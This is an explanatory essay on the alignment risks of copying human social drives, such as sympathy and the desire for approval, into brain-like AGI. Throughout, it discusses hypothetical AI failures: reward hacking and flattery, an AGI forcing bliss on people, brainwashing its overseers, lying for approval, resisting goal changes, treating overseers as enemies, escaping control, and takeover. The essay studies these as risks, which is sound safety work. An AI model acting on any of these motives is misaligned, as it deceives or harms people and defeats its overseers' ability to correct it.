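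This confusion is easy to introduce, because people's choices reflect what they expect to happen next. Someone who eats vegetables for their health may hate the taste, but an AI that only watched them choose could conclude they enjoy vegetables. If people compare short clips of behaviour and prefer those that end in a promising position, a standard method of learning rewards from their choices can learn V instead of r.

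Programmers who write a reward function by hand often add rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning. This could be dangerous in a copy of the human social drives. For example, an AGI that got a modest reward for being beside someone in distress, as a step towards comforting them, might have a reason to let the distress continue.

### How hard the agent optimises

Many of these failures stem from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how language models exploit flawed rewards, a higher score early in training usually means a better answer. Stronger optimisation then pushes the model towards answers that were rare in the data used to build the evaluator. Superficial qualities begin to determine the score, and the model may become wordy or flattering.

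The harm from optimising an imperfect measure depends partly on how often extreme errors occur. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) examines what happens to the true goal when an optimiser keeps only the options that score highest on such a measure. If extremely good options are more common than extremely large errors (the goal has the heavier tail), strong optimisation remains useful. As the errors' tail gets heavier, more of the top scorers are options that the measure badly overrates. At first, further optimisation stops helping. With still heavier-tailed errors it does harm, and in some cases the expected true value falls without limit.

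A more capable agent can be worse than a less capable one with the same goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares two robots. One with an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. A superintelligent one that maximised an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The paper gives conditions under which nearly any fixed goal defined by outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces good results.

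Copying drives from the brain could be a way to supply that information without putting it into words. A partial copy would supply less of it, and nobody knows how much would be enough. The result also concerns goals that judge only outcomes, so it might not apply to an AGI with a copied drive that made it averse to the act of hurting someone, whatever the consequences.

Cross and colleagues suggest another way to limit optimisation, an AI design called a quantiliser. It chooses at random from, say, the best tenth of the available actions instead of always taking the one with the highest score. If only a few actions exploit an error in the goal, the quantiliser will usually choose one that doesn't.

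### Changing the goal along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that an incomplete goal can work well if it doesn't stay fixed. The simplest remedy in their model is to make the robot leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was, so that any gain by the robot's standards is a real gain. But it is hard to protect attributes that nobody remembered to specify.

In another version, the person checks on the robot at regular intervals and can give it a new goal or switch it off. These checks don't help with a wasteful robot, because it might destroy a great deal of something valuable for a trivial gain. The only safe choice is to switch it off at once. This version therefore assumes an efficient robot, which reduces an attribute omitted from its goal only when doing so serves that goal.

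Theorem 3 covers this case. The sensitivity of attribute i is (∂U/∂*s*ᵢ)/(∂C/∂*s*ᵢ), the utility gained per extra unit of resources spent on it. If the goal covers the J attributes with the highest current sensitivities, any small improvement by the robot's standards also raises true utility, because resources move from attributes with lower sensitivity to those with higher sensitivity. As the favoured attributes grow, their sensitivities may fall, and the person has to change the goal before further shifts lower true utility. True utility keeps rising as long as the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to update the goal in time and the J + 1 highest sensitivities are not all equal.

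The two remedies work best together. If at each check the person tells the robot to trade off only the most and least sensitive attributes and leave the others alone, the world converges on the best possible state, even though the robot's goal is always incomplete.

That is encouraging for a partial copy, because its designers could start with an incomplete list of human values. They would still have to notice when something important was becoming scarce, and the AI would have to let them change its goal, which a real AGI might not do.

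### Whether an AI that cares very slightly would spare people

The same mathematics helps with a dispute about whether a misaligned superintelligence would leave humanity alone. Some optimists say it would, because the solar system is so large that it wouldn't need the Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), replies that an AI with no wish to spare the Earth wouldn't do so just because it would lose little. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of the light by leaving a gap for the Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, which he doesn't give to everyone who would like it.

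An AI may also find the Earth worth using. One reason, given in Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, is that it could burn living things for energy to get its other projects going sooner. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the calculation, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area.

Yudkowsky is arguing about an AI that does not care about people at all. In the budget example, a good with a weight of zero gets nothing, however large the budget. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that the weight would be exactly zero. He argues that humans, the only example of a highly intelligent mind, spend well over a millionth of their resources on protecting the preferences of weaker creatures, so he sees little basis for confidence that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources this way. He still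 puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent.

A billionth of the Sun's output would supply the Earth's sunlight twice over, but a trillionth would supply only about 1/450 of it. A trillionth could still keep people alive somewhere else. At 100 watts each, eight billion human bodies need 800 gigawatts, and a trillionth of the Sun's output is nearly 500 times that.

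But Christiano measures kindness as a share of resources, which makes most sense for an agent whose wants have diminishing returns. The agent with logarithms in its goal gives each want a share of its resources in proportion to the want's weight, even when that weight is very small. If an agent's wants were all linear, a slight concern for people would get nothing unless helping them happened to be the best use of its resources. If concern for people had logarithmic returns and everything else were linear, a rich enough agent would devote a fixed amount of resources to people, however much richer it became.

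Yudkowsky expects an AI with a hundred different wants to have at least one that could always use more energy. He also doubts that an AI content with "enough" would stay that way, since building a greedier successor might be an easy way to get enough. But an AI with an insatiable want would still have reason to satisfy a small want whose first units are worth a great deal to it. People who expect such an AI to kill everyone therefore need to argue that its concern for people would be absent, linear (with each unit worth as much as the last) or directed at the wrong thing.

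Soares doubts that another mind would be kind in the human way, but he argues mainly that an AI's kindness would be directed at the wrong thing. An AI could, for example, grant people's wishes carelessly and let them ruin themselves. It might also find something close to helping people that it liked better, and use the resources for that. Christiano replies that ordinary kindness doesn't go wrong so easily. If people tried to help some creatures and the creatures hated it, most people would try something else. Soares came to take more seriously the possibility that an AI would keep people alive and alter them to suit its tastes.

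A stronger desire involving the same creatures can also outweigh a small amount of kindness. People spend money on protecting animals, but much more on eating them. Christiano explicitly left such conflicts out of his argument.

A copy of human sympathy would presumably begin with far more than a billionth of the AGI's concern, so substitution could be a greater problem than weak sympathy. If the copied drive responded just as strongly to simulated people, or to redesigned people who were easier to please, the AGI might find that it could satisfy its sympathy with fewer resources without the original people.

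## What the social drives do, and what would follow from leaving each one out

In the budget example, four goods were separate items, each with its own weight. Human social drives may be harder to separate. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes that a single small circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem makes people care how their friends feel and want their friends' good opinion. In this account, the same kind of circuit makes people enjoy an enemy's misery when its sign is reversed. The harm done by leaving something out therefore depends on how the circuit works.

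### How another person's feelings become a reward

As with Rita's remark, the steering part of the brain needs an indirect way to register that a friend is sad. Byrnes's account begins with crude innate detectors for faces, voices, the human gait and so on. When one fires, it switches on a signal he calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species). Learned predictors extend the signal to thoughts of people who aren't present.

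For a fraction of a second, the signal turns attention away from one's own bodily sensations. The part of the cortex that represents bodily feelings can then represent whatever feeling fits the rest of the current thought, which is about the other person. If Zoe looks stressed, the representation of stress becomes active.

Another predictor turns this into something the steering part can use. Over years, it has learned that the feeling of stress in the cortex goes with actual stress in the body, and it now produces the same output for Zoe's stress. Byrnes calls this a "transient empathetic simulation", though he thinks even that may be too grand a name for a learned association between Zoe and stress. The predictor learns only while attention is on one's own body. If it learned all the time, it would stop responding to Zoe's stress, because her stress is a poor predictor of one's own.

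This is different from the stress that Zoe causes. If she is a tyrannical boss, an employee will tense up when she approaches, even if she is in a good mood. A separate predictor, which works from sight, learns that pattern.

The steering part can now estimate how the other person feels, and two further quantities determine the reward. One is whether the other person registers as a friend or an enemy. The other is arousal, a momentary jump in alertness when an encounter seems important. A boss and a neighbour may both count as friends, but the boss's mood usually has more effect. Byrnes draws all this as a diagram, which a rough formula can summarise:

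reward = *a* × *f* × *p*

Here *p* is how pleased the other person seems, and is negative if they seem to be suffering. The friend-or-enemy setting, *f*, is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and *a* is the level of arousal.

The formula does not refer to what the other person thinks of you. Byrnes believes the desire to be liked comes from when the circuit responds. It responds especially strongly when someone makes eye contact with you, turns to face you, or walks up and says "hey". At such moments the other person is nearly always thinking about you. The thought just before the reward is therefore "Zoe is pleased with me", and a desire for that develops in the learning part.

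*Social drives 1* divides the circuit's rewards into four streams.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: wanting them to be happy | Approval Reward: wanting them to like and admire one |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting them to suffer | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick a fight with them |

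Even a perfect copy of the circuit could produce the wrong mixture of compassion and desire for admiration. Byrnes imagines a woman called Phoebe, who barely reacts to people at the edge of her vision but reacts reliably to eye contact. Because her circuit tends to fire during eye contact, she would grow up with a strong desire for admiration and rather less compassion.

According to *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, an AGI that only watched videos of people could develop Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, presumably because nobody on the screen is reacting to it. Byrnes would therefore have it talk to live humans as well. Developers would be tempted to skip this to save time, which could leave the AGI without Approval Reward even if they had written the code for it. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, he estimates that a brain-like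 AGI running at 1,000 times human speed could get 20 years of experience in about a week, unless it had to wait for people to answer.

### Which parts have evidence behind them

Byrnes is less confident about the later parts of his account. He is sure of the innate detectors and learned predictors, and feels "pretty good" about the role of attention and the brief simulation, but he describes the specific social circuits as speculative and "oversimplified at best".

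The case for the detectors is strong because almost all animals behave differently towards their own kind, whether in mating, fighting, parenting or herding, and so must have some way to recognise them. Byrnes places the visual detectors in or near the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that processes sight. Arousal also has a known source, the locus coeruleus, a cluster of about 30,000 neurons in humans. Its activity can rise and fall within half a second, which is fast enough for the role he proposes. But he can only guess where to find the two parts that make the circuit social, the conspecific signal and the friend-or-enemy setting.

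Experiments on rats are consistent with the theory but don't require it. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* cites Márquez and colleagues, who found in 2015 that rats in a T-shaped maze would choose the arm that helped another rat. In a 2014 experiment by Bartal and colleagues, rats freed a trapped rat only when they felt friendly towards it. Byrnes points out that something much simpler could explain these results, such as an innate liking for the squeak of a happy rat. He couldn't find evidence either way on whether rats make plans to hurt a rat they hate.

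He suggests looking for the conspecific signal by finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing where its neurons lead, and studying each destination in turn. Until someone finds the circuit, imagining it without some of its parts shows only what the hypothesis implies.

### Sympathy without Approval

An agent with Sympathy Reward alone would want people to feel good, regardless of what else those people wanted. Byrnes thinks a superintelligent one might strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin drips, or kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", hypothetical matter structured to feel as much pleasure as possible. He doesn't consider this the worst possible future. But he wants people to be free to keep living normal lives or to turn themselves into something radically new, and he thinks the vast majority of people would agree.

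However, *p* measures people's feelings and not their wishes, so this drive treats a climber who is cold, exhausted and determined to reach the summit only as someone in distress. *Social drives 1* traces some human temptations to the same source, such as slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink, as well as the lobotomies that doctors once performed. Byrnes thinks that Approval Reward usually outweighs this drive, because it leads people to respect others' preferences and take pride in doing so.

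An AGI with sympathy alone might also stop paying attention to people who were suffering. A friend's suffering is unpleasant to watch, which is a reason to relieve it but equally a reason to look away. Byrnes thinks people look away less than they might partly because they like to see themselves as compassionate, a motive that comes from Approval Reward and that this AGI would lack. If the AGI were powerful, though, it would probably prefer to force bliss on people, because looking away only ends a punishment, while a world full of ecstatic people would bring a constant reward.

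There is a little human evidence that a lopsided mixture of social drives can be harmless. Byrnes suspects that many autistic people have an especially weak drive to be admired and a more typical level of compassion, and they are not known for forcing happiness on anyone. This evidence is limited because the drive he describes is weak rather than missing, and because nobody has ever had the means to make the whole world blissful.

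People would disagree about how much this omission matters. Carlsmith's friends, who would be content with endless bliss, might not mind it. For people who also value freedom, achievement or real relationships, almost everything they care about except pleasure would be missing.

### Approval without Sympathy

The reverse case, an agent with Approval Reward alone, would look much better at first. It would be pleased when people it admired were pleased with it. It would often help them, since people tend to like those who help them. It would also absorb their norms and feel bad about breaking them. It would have a reason not to strap people to a table, since few people approve of anyone who does that to them.

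However, it would be only about as humane as the people it looked up to. Byrnes writes in the discussion under *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that the norms people absorb in this way can be totally arbitrary. If the people he respected thought genocide was awesome, he says, he probably would too. He thinks that other innate drives, such as those for avoiding pain and bonding with friends, gently push a society's norms back towards things that suit people. An AGI without sympathy would add nothing to that push.

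The AGI would also have no direct reason to care about anyone who couldn't think well of it, such as babies, people with severe dementia and people not yet born. It would look after them only to please, or to avoid shocking, somebody whose opinion mattered to it.

Byrnes expects an AGI that wants immediate approval to be sycophantic toward the people whose opinions matter to it. One that wants approval in the long run might brainwash those people into adoring it, then modify their brains so that they could adore it more than any human has ever adored anything.

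But Approval Reward also produces pride, which is harder to satisfy by cheating. Byrnes thinks people constantly imagine how they look to those they admire, and get a weaker version of the reward that real praise would bring. Someone can be moved by how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, and has nothing to gain by manipulating either. An agent proud of its honesty would have a reason to tell the truth even when a lie would win more praise, but its behaviour would depend on what it had learned to be proud of. There is a separate dispute about whether its pride would survive if nobody could ever catch or punish it.

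### Two sources of pride

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two ways a man called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" way, his friends and favourite celebrities admire people who know about wine. Bob enjoys their approval when he talks about wine, and later he enjoys just imagining it.

In the "desire-first" way, Bob loves drinking wine. He finds other enthusiasts exciting and begins to admire them, and Approval Reward then makes him want to be someone they would admire. His own enthusiasm may also affect his sense of what a listener feels, so talking about wine feels like giving pleasure. Byrnes knows an eight-year-old who begs to show an adult how he beats a video game, and beams afterwards even though the adult has repeatedly said he doesn't care.

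Byrnes used to attribute this second effect to a mistaken belief that other people share one's tastes. If that were the whole explanation, a clever AGI would soon correct the mistake and the pride would fade. He now leans towards cross-talk between thoughts as the explanation, which needs no false belief and so might last in a more intelligent mind. He considers this an important question to settle.

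He prefers the desire-first route for an AGI. Suppose the designers make it admire a man named Hugh. Hugh will sometimes approve because the AGI was honest and sometimes because it only seemed honest. Both cases end in his approval, so the AGI will probably learn to want the approval itself and be "happy to lie, cheat, and steal" for it. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because how the AGI comes across helps it predict how Hugh will react a moment later.

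Byrnes hopes to get honesty from the dislike of confusion instead, and he explains his own scruples the same way. By itself, this dislike doesn't improve safety, since any agent with goals has reason to avoid confusion. Together with Approval Reward, it could lead an AGI to love clear explanations, admire people who give them, and take pride in working out the truth and sharing it. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even by someone who wouldn't much mind, but he hardly worries about annoying people by disagreeing when he is confident he's right.

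If he is correct, this kind of honesty needs both drives. An AGI that disliked confusion but didn't care about approval might understand a great deal and see no point in telling anyone. One that wanted approval but didn't particularly dislike confusion might say whatever pleased people.

The desire-first route might also make up for some missing sympathy. Byrnes thinks compassion becomes something to be proud of because everyone learns from experience that compassionate people are good to have around. An agent without Sympathy Reward might arrive at the same pride, and then be kind because it saw itself as kind. But a child learns the value of compassion by being helped when in trouble, and an AGI that never needed help might not learn it.

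### How strong sympathy should be

If an AGI has both drives, their relative strength still matters. Byrnes argues that if Sympathy Reward were overwhelmingly strong, the AGI would force bliss on everyone, and if it were vanishingly weak, it would have no effect. So there should be a range in between where it does something important without overriding every other motive. The imaginary pessimist in his dialogue grudgingly accepts this but points out that nobody knows the right setting.

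The argument leaves open the possibility that an AGI has enough sympathy to help people but not enough to force bliss on them. In an invented example, let *s* be the strength of its sympathy. Relieving someone's ordinary distress raises their pleasure by 1 and takes 0.1 in effort, so the AGI will help only if *s* is above 0.1. Forcing bliss on someone raises their pleasure from 1 to 10 but hurts the AGI's pride by 9, so it will do that only if 9*s* is more than 9, which means *s* must be above 1. Any *s* between 0.1 and 1 therefore gives an AGI that helps people and leaves them free.

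Suppose better technology raises the available bliss from 10 to 1,000. The gain is then 999, and the AGI will force bliss on people if *s* is above about 0.009. At that level, sympathy is too weak to make the AGI help with ordinary troubles, so the safe range has disappeared. The range would come back if sympathy stopped counting pleasure above 10, or if the wound to the AGI's pride grew with the bliss. The safe range exists only if the drives level off in suitable ways, and a setting that worked in testing could fail once the AGI had invented something new.

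The pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue worries about a slower failure. An AGI that wanted bliss and also wanted to follow society's norms might gradually shift the norms until they permitted bliss, perhaps without intending to. The optimist answers that an AGI proud of respecting people would notice the drift and object to it. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, while a single powerful AGI could plan ahead. Byrnes concludes that the failure is possible in practice but not inevitable. The optimist assumes that the AGI's pride covers long-term effects as fully as its sympathy does, which designers would have to check.

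### An agent with neither drive

An agent without Sympathy or Approval would treat people well only when it stood to gain. Byrnes assumes that the first brain-like AGI will be like this and will lie and cheat whenever that benefits it.

One mistake could remove both drives, because they come from the same circuit. If the conspecific signal never came on, or if arousal stayed at zero, the circuit would produce no reward of either kind. Accidentally losing both may therefore be more likely than losing only one.

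A commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* suggested that self-interest might take the place of a missing social drive. Being nice to people is useful in nearly every environment, so an agent might learn it as a general habit. Byrnes replied that people abandon habits when their circumstances change. Driving was illegal and dangerous for him throughout his childhood, but he drove without hesitation as soon as he was old enough. He added that using a bookmark is usually a good idea, yet nobody regards it as a moral duty. In his view, an innate concern for what other people think helps turn useful rules into moral ones. His answer seems right for a capable AGI, which would quickly notice when kindness was no longer useful to it.

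### Whether empathy would appear by itself

The whole analysis assumes that an agent without a drive for sympathy will not feel sympathy. Beren Millidge, who works on machine learning and computational neuroscience, disputes this in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023).

He starts from the fact that a brain can't experience every situation in advance, so it has to learn a model that predicts how rewarding a new one will be. Its representations of "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" probably have a lot in common, because keeping them entirely separate would mean learning and storing every such concept twice. The reward model will therefore tend to treat another's pain as somewhat bad, even if the only innate drives are selfish. On this view, empathy didn't have to evolve separately, and evolution has often had to limit it.

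The theory predicts that empathy is widespread among mammals and strongest towards those who resemble oneself. Millidge cites rats that became more sensitive to pain after seeing another rat receive shocks, and rats that refused to pull a lever for food if doing so shocked another rat. People empathise more with species closely related to their own. He also cites a brain-imaging study in which Israeli Jewish and Palestinian Arab adolescents at first responded with empathy to people on both sides, then suppressed it for the other side.

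If Millidge is right, failing to copy sympathy might not be a disaster, because an AGI would learn some of it anyway. He cautions that an AGI spread across a data centre may represent itself very differently from a human, which would weaken the effect. He adds that a larger reward model might generalise more broadly, but might also draw finer distinctions between self and other.

Byrnes's reply depends on those distinctions. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu may feel positive about feta until the first bite. After that, the child's feelings about the two foods are independent. In the same way, a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but the sight brings no hug, and learning soon corrects the reward model. Byrnes accepts that the representations overlap and that the overlap lasts, but he denies that it can keep motivating anyone unless some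 evolved mechanism prevents the correction. His own proposed circuit has such a mechanism: its predictor stops learning while it is responding to someone else's feelings.

Some spillover does seem to last. Many adults still tense up when they see someone else punched in the stomach. Byrnes answers that a needless flinch does almost no harm, and 50 of them are worth it if one more prevents an injury, so the brain has little reason to unlearn the reaction. He thinks the brain devotes perhaps 10,000 times as many neurons to judging whether a thought is good or bad as to judging when to flinch. A motive strong enough to make people risk torture for others would have given the brain many chances to learn the difference between harm to oneself and harm to someone else.

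The animal evidence can't show whether Byrnes or Millidge is right, because every mammal has both a cortex that learns and a hypothalamus that might contain a drive. Byrnes has the stronger argument about learning, since it's hard to see why a reward model that keeps updating would go on making the same large mistake for life. Millidge's case would be stronger for an agent that stopped learning early.

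The Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Empathy is not in our genes* (2018) that people learn through social interaction to catch others' feelings automatically. If so, an AGI with an unusual upbringing might never acquire this response. Her claim is partly compatible with Byrnes's theory, in which the predictor that matches one's own feelings to another's is learned and only the reward is innate.

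Kaj Sotala takes a position between Byrnes and Millidge in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023). Two people carrying a table across a room usually know without speaking who should take which end, because each can simulate what the other would prefer. Sotala thinks any AI that follows instructions well will need this ability. Kindness then requires one extra component, which makes the AI value the outcomes that the people it simulates want.

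Sotala's extra component resembles a drive, so he and Byrnes agree that something has to be added. But his component rewards an AGI when other people get what they want, whereas Sympathy Reward rewards it when they feel good. An AGI with Sotala's version would therefore have no reason to drug a contented person who had refused the drug. He worries that it might still adopt the preferences of one person or a small group and impose them on everyone else. It is also not obvious when to override a wish, as parents do with small children, and he thinks the answers depend heavily on culture.

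### Removing the unkind drives

Byrnes would deliberately leave out Schadenfreude and Provocation, which arise only when *f* is negative. He would do this by fixing *f* at a positive value, so that the AGI would never regard anyone as an enemy. He isn't worried that the AGI would let bullies have their way, because it could oppose them out of sympathy for their victims.

He suspects that separate groups of cells handle the friendly and hostile streams, even though they work in similar ways, but that Sympathy and Approval come from the same cells in different situations. If so, engineers would find it easier to drop the hostile half of the table than to control the balance within the friendly half.

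Taking out spite could still damage sympathy, which relies on briefly simulating another's feelings with predictors that learned from the agent's own. An AGI that had never felt spite might be unable to recognize it in others, and Byrnes fears that leaving out any major emotion could disrupt the simulation. One remedy would be to include spite at a very low level, or only during training. Another would be to rely on labelled concepts of human emotions, so the AGI wouldn't need to feel them. The second seems safer if it works, because even a faint wish for people to suffer might have large effects in a very powerful agent.

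*Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* calls the general situation "a bit of a mess". Byrnes once suggested that a bad motive, jealousy, might be inseparable from a good one, fairness. He did not claim to know whether both develop from the same innate reactions, but if they do, an AGI that could not feel jealous might not object to injustice either. He also thinks that people who punish rule-breakers are often treating them as enemies, so an AGI that saw no one as an enemy might need some other motive to defend a norm.

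The desire to be feared looks safer to leave out. Byrnes proposes a parallel circuit that rewards a person when someone else seems frightened or submissive, and he thinks this is why some people seek dominance for its own sake. None of the good effects he hopes to copy appears to depend on this desire.

### Love, play and other drives outside the circuit

Humans have many other social drives, and Byrnes thinks each has its own circuitry. He lists love, lust, play, loneliness, various moods, and a general drive to think about other people and spend time with them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he writes that he basically sees no use for these in alignment. He doubts that an AGI needs to love humanity in any special sense, because he expects the engineering behind companionate love to be much like that behind Sympathy and Approval.

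Yet he makes an exception for interest in other people. He would make paying attention to them at least somewhat rewarding for the AGI, because otherwise the main circuit might rarely fire. He thinks this interest, along with love, helps explain why people stay with a suffering friend when they could look away. Neither is on his short list of drives to copy, but a copy without them could have a working sympathy circuit that it rarely used.

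The remaining drives might matter more if an AGI escaped human control and decided the future by itself. Byrnes says such an AGI would need a far more accurate idea of goodness than one that only gave advice, because it could build whatever future it wanted. If it had no drive to play, it might see no reason to leave any play in that future, and the same goes for romance or companionship.

Sympathy would give things like games and companionship some protection, since people enjoy games and suffer when they are lonely. But it would protect them only as sources of pleasure, and the AGI might find a more efficient source. The drive for approval would protect them because people want them, but only as long as the people who wanted them were still around.

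## Drives that respond to the wrong beings or reward the wrong thing

An AGI could have Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward at sensible strengths and still treat people as badly as an AGI with neither. Byrnes's circuit responds only to someone the agent thinks of as a person. Its reward is *a* × *f* × *p*, where *a* is that person's importance, *f* is their friend-or-enemy status and *p* is their apparent pleasure. An error in any of these inputs can stop the AGI from sympathizing with people, and the wrong sign on *f* would make their pain rewarding.

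### Recognising people, seen and unseen

The brain's innate person detectors are crude. Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes the visual ones as picking up fairly simple patterns of blobs and movement. A similarly crude spider detector reacts to centipedes and can miss a venomous spider that looks odd and sits still. A person detector presumably makes similar mistakes. Engineers could probably do better with ordinary machine learning, and Byrnes is sure that adequate detectors for human speech already exist.

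Making the drive respond to people who are only thought about is harder. *Social drives 1* uses spiders to explain the problem. If the brain issued punishment only when a spider was in view, someone who saw one could close their eyes and feel better. They might stay uneasy for a while, but without further punishment they would learn that unseen spiders are fine. The brain's learned predictors prevent this by triggering the innate reaction themselves, so even the thought of a nearby spider brings real punishment.

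If engineers copied the face and voice detectors but not these predictors, the AGI would care about whoever was on camera and soon learn that suffering off camera didn't reduce its reward.

Even people respond only weakly to absent strangers. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that compassion doesn't grow with the number of victims, and often fades unless one victim becomes vivid. Byrnes replied that a news report about a distant earthquake is several steps removed from the sights and sounds that drive the circuit. An AGI with wide responsibilities would know most people only through such reports.

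### Who counts as a friend, and who matters

A strongly negative *f* produces an urge to attack, a mildly negative one produces dislike, and a positive one produces a feeling of being on the same team. Byrnes is unsure how the brain sets *f*. He guesses that we come to see people as friends partly because we associate them with good things, such as bringing us food when we're hungry, and as enemies because we associate them with bad things.

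The setting *f* would have to change quickly to fit everyday experience. A reader asked how a soldier can feel compassion for a wounded opponent. Byrnes answered that *f* depends on which aspect of a person one is thinking about, and can flip within a second or two. Someone who calls Genghis Khan's massacres catastrophic and then admits he was a talented leader may treat him as an enemy and then as a friend in the same sentence. The reader felt that Byrnes was adding parts to the model as the questions came in, and Byrnes agreed that much of his answer was low-confidence brainstorming. A setting that flips this easily could explain almost any mixture of kindness and cruelty, which makes it hard to test.

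Copying it could also be dangerous. In another of Byrnes's examples, a child who loves juice but has none watches Sally drink hers. The frustrated child begins to see Sally as an enemy and looks for an excuse to pick a fight. An AGI might come to see its overseers the same way if they kept refusing it things it wanted. Fixing *f* at a positive value, as Byrnes suggests, would prevent that.

It would not protect people from a fall in *a*, which reflects how much seems to be at stake for the agent in an encounter. The more powerful an AGI became, the less any one human could help or harm it. If its arousal worked like a human's, *a* might shrink towards zero for nearly everyone, and its sympathy and desire for approval would shrink too. Engineers would need to tie *a* to something other than the AGI's own interests.

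### Why sympathy rewards looking away

*Social drives 1* lists five ways sympathy can fail to respond to someone who is suffering. An observer may not be thinking about the sufferer, or may be thinking about them without registering them as a person, for instance by attending to a deformity instead of a face. The observer may see them as an enemy, which reverses sympathy, or as unimportant, which weakens it. Or the observer may wrongly believe the sufferer is doing well.

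These mistakes can be motivated, because any of the five would spare the observer the unpleasantness of sympathy. Someone who passes a beggar can look away, decide that he is a crook, or decide that he is probably fine. Byrnes thinks all five happen in practice, and that the real puzzle is why anyone ever keeps their attention on a person who is suffering.

Besides pride, love and an interest in other people, he credits anxiety with helping to sustain sympathy, because it can force a person's attention back to something they would rather forget. For example, someone may be unable to stop worrying that insects are suffering in enormous numbers. Leaving anxiety out of an AGI might therefore remove one of the things that keep sympathy working, even though it seems like an obvious thing to omit.

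Pride also gives people less reason to help someone far away. People judge how compassionate someone is mainly by watching them with the person who needs help. If Alice is abroad while Bob suffers, nobody learns how compassionate she is. If she spends a relaxed hour with him, helps a little and leaves, she looks callous, even though she did more than those who stayed away. A blogger called Jai jokingly named this habit of blaming whoever gets involved in a problem the "Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics". The wish to look compassionate may therefore keep Alice with Bob once she is there, but also give her a reason not to visit. An AGI with both drives could learn to avoid finding out about problems.

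### What psychologists have found about dehumanization

Dehumanization means seeing other people as less than fully human. *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization* (Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on how it relates to emotion. Much of this research separates primary emotions, such as fear and pleasure, which people also attribute to animals, from secondary ones, such as guilt and nostalgia, which they consider uniquely human. In three studies published in 2001, students from the Canary Islands and mainland Spain judged secondary emotions more typical of their own group but attributed primary emotions equally to both groups. Another study found this bias in children aged 6–7 and 10–11 when they considered how their own side and the other side would react to the results of national football matches.

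The bias may affect behaviour too. In further studies, people who expressed secondary emotions received kinder treatment and better evaluations, but only from members of their own group.

In a brain-imaging study, the medial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in social perception, did not become active when participants saw groups that disgusted them, such as homeless people. That fits Byrnes's idea that someone can look at a person without thinking of them as a person. But the region belongs to the learning part of the brain, so the result doesn't show whether an innate signal failed.

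Other findings suggest that hostility explains some of what looks like a denial of humanity. When researchers used unflattering emotions that people consider uniquely human, participants attributed more of them to the other group, so they seem to have been judging how good the group was rather than how human. Anger and fear were also associated with outright denials of human status as strongly as disgust was. If hostility is a large part of the problem, an AGI that could not see anyone as an enemy would avoid much of it. But Giner-Sorolla and colleagues mostly report the direction of the effects and not their size, so it is unclear how much of the problem would remain.

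One experiment is mildly encouraging for Byrnes's plan to have an AGI learn detailed concepts of human emotions. Participants read about members of another group who felt four primary emotions over two occasions. Participants dehumanized the group less when each occasion mixed a pleasant emotion with an unpleasant one, such as joy with fear, presumably because mixed feelings are a sign of a complex inner life.

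### Teddy bears, chatbots and insects

Sympathy can also respond to things that don't warrant it. Byrnes gives a silly example, someone who works to improve the welfare of teddy bears, and a real one, Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help LaMDA, a chatbot he believed was sentient. Insects may be another case, but people disagree about whether they feel anything. Engineers who wanted to get an AGI's "moral circle" right would have to settle such disagreements or find a way around them.

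The range of beings that trigger social drives also seems to vary with culture. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes speculates that realistic images seemed alive to adults in the Near East until some time between about 1300 and 800 BC. People fed and dressed statues and took them to visit other idols.

In humans, this kind of mistake usually wastes some time and money. An AGI could do more harm with it. For example, it might fill warehouses with smiling dolls if they set off its detectors as strongly as happy people did. People don't seem very tempted to do this. As Byrnes notes, few people want to watch a film whose characters are happy throughout. But he doesn't identify the mechanism that holds people back, so engineers couldn't be sure of copying it.

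His gut feeling is that an AGI's detectors should respond to people and not to animals, and that animals would then do well because people want them to. He adds that people mostly want this when it requires no sacrifice from them. Treating animals well often does require sacrifice, so his choice could leave many animals no better off than they are now.

### When another's pain becomes rewarding

A negative *f* would reverse both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. The agent would want people to be miserable and to be displeased with it, so it would have no desire for approval to restrain its cruelty.

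A programmer could cause this with a misplaced minus sign, but an omission might also cause it. Byrnes expects the brain to represent friend and enemy with two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as it does hunger and fullness. If engineers copied the enemy group but missed the friend group, they would have copied spite without sympathy, and nothing would inhibit the spite.

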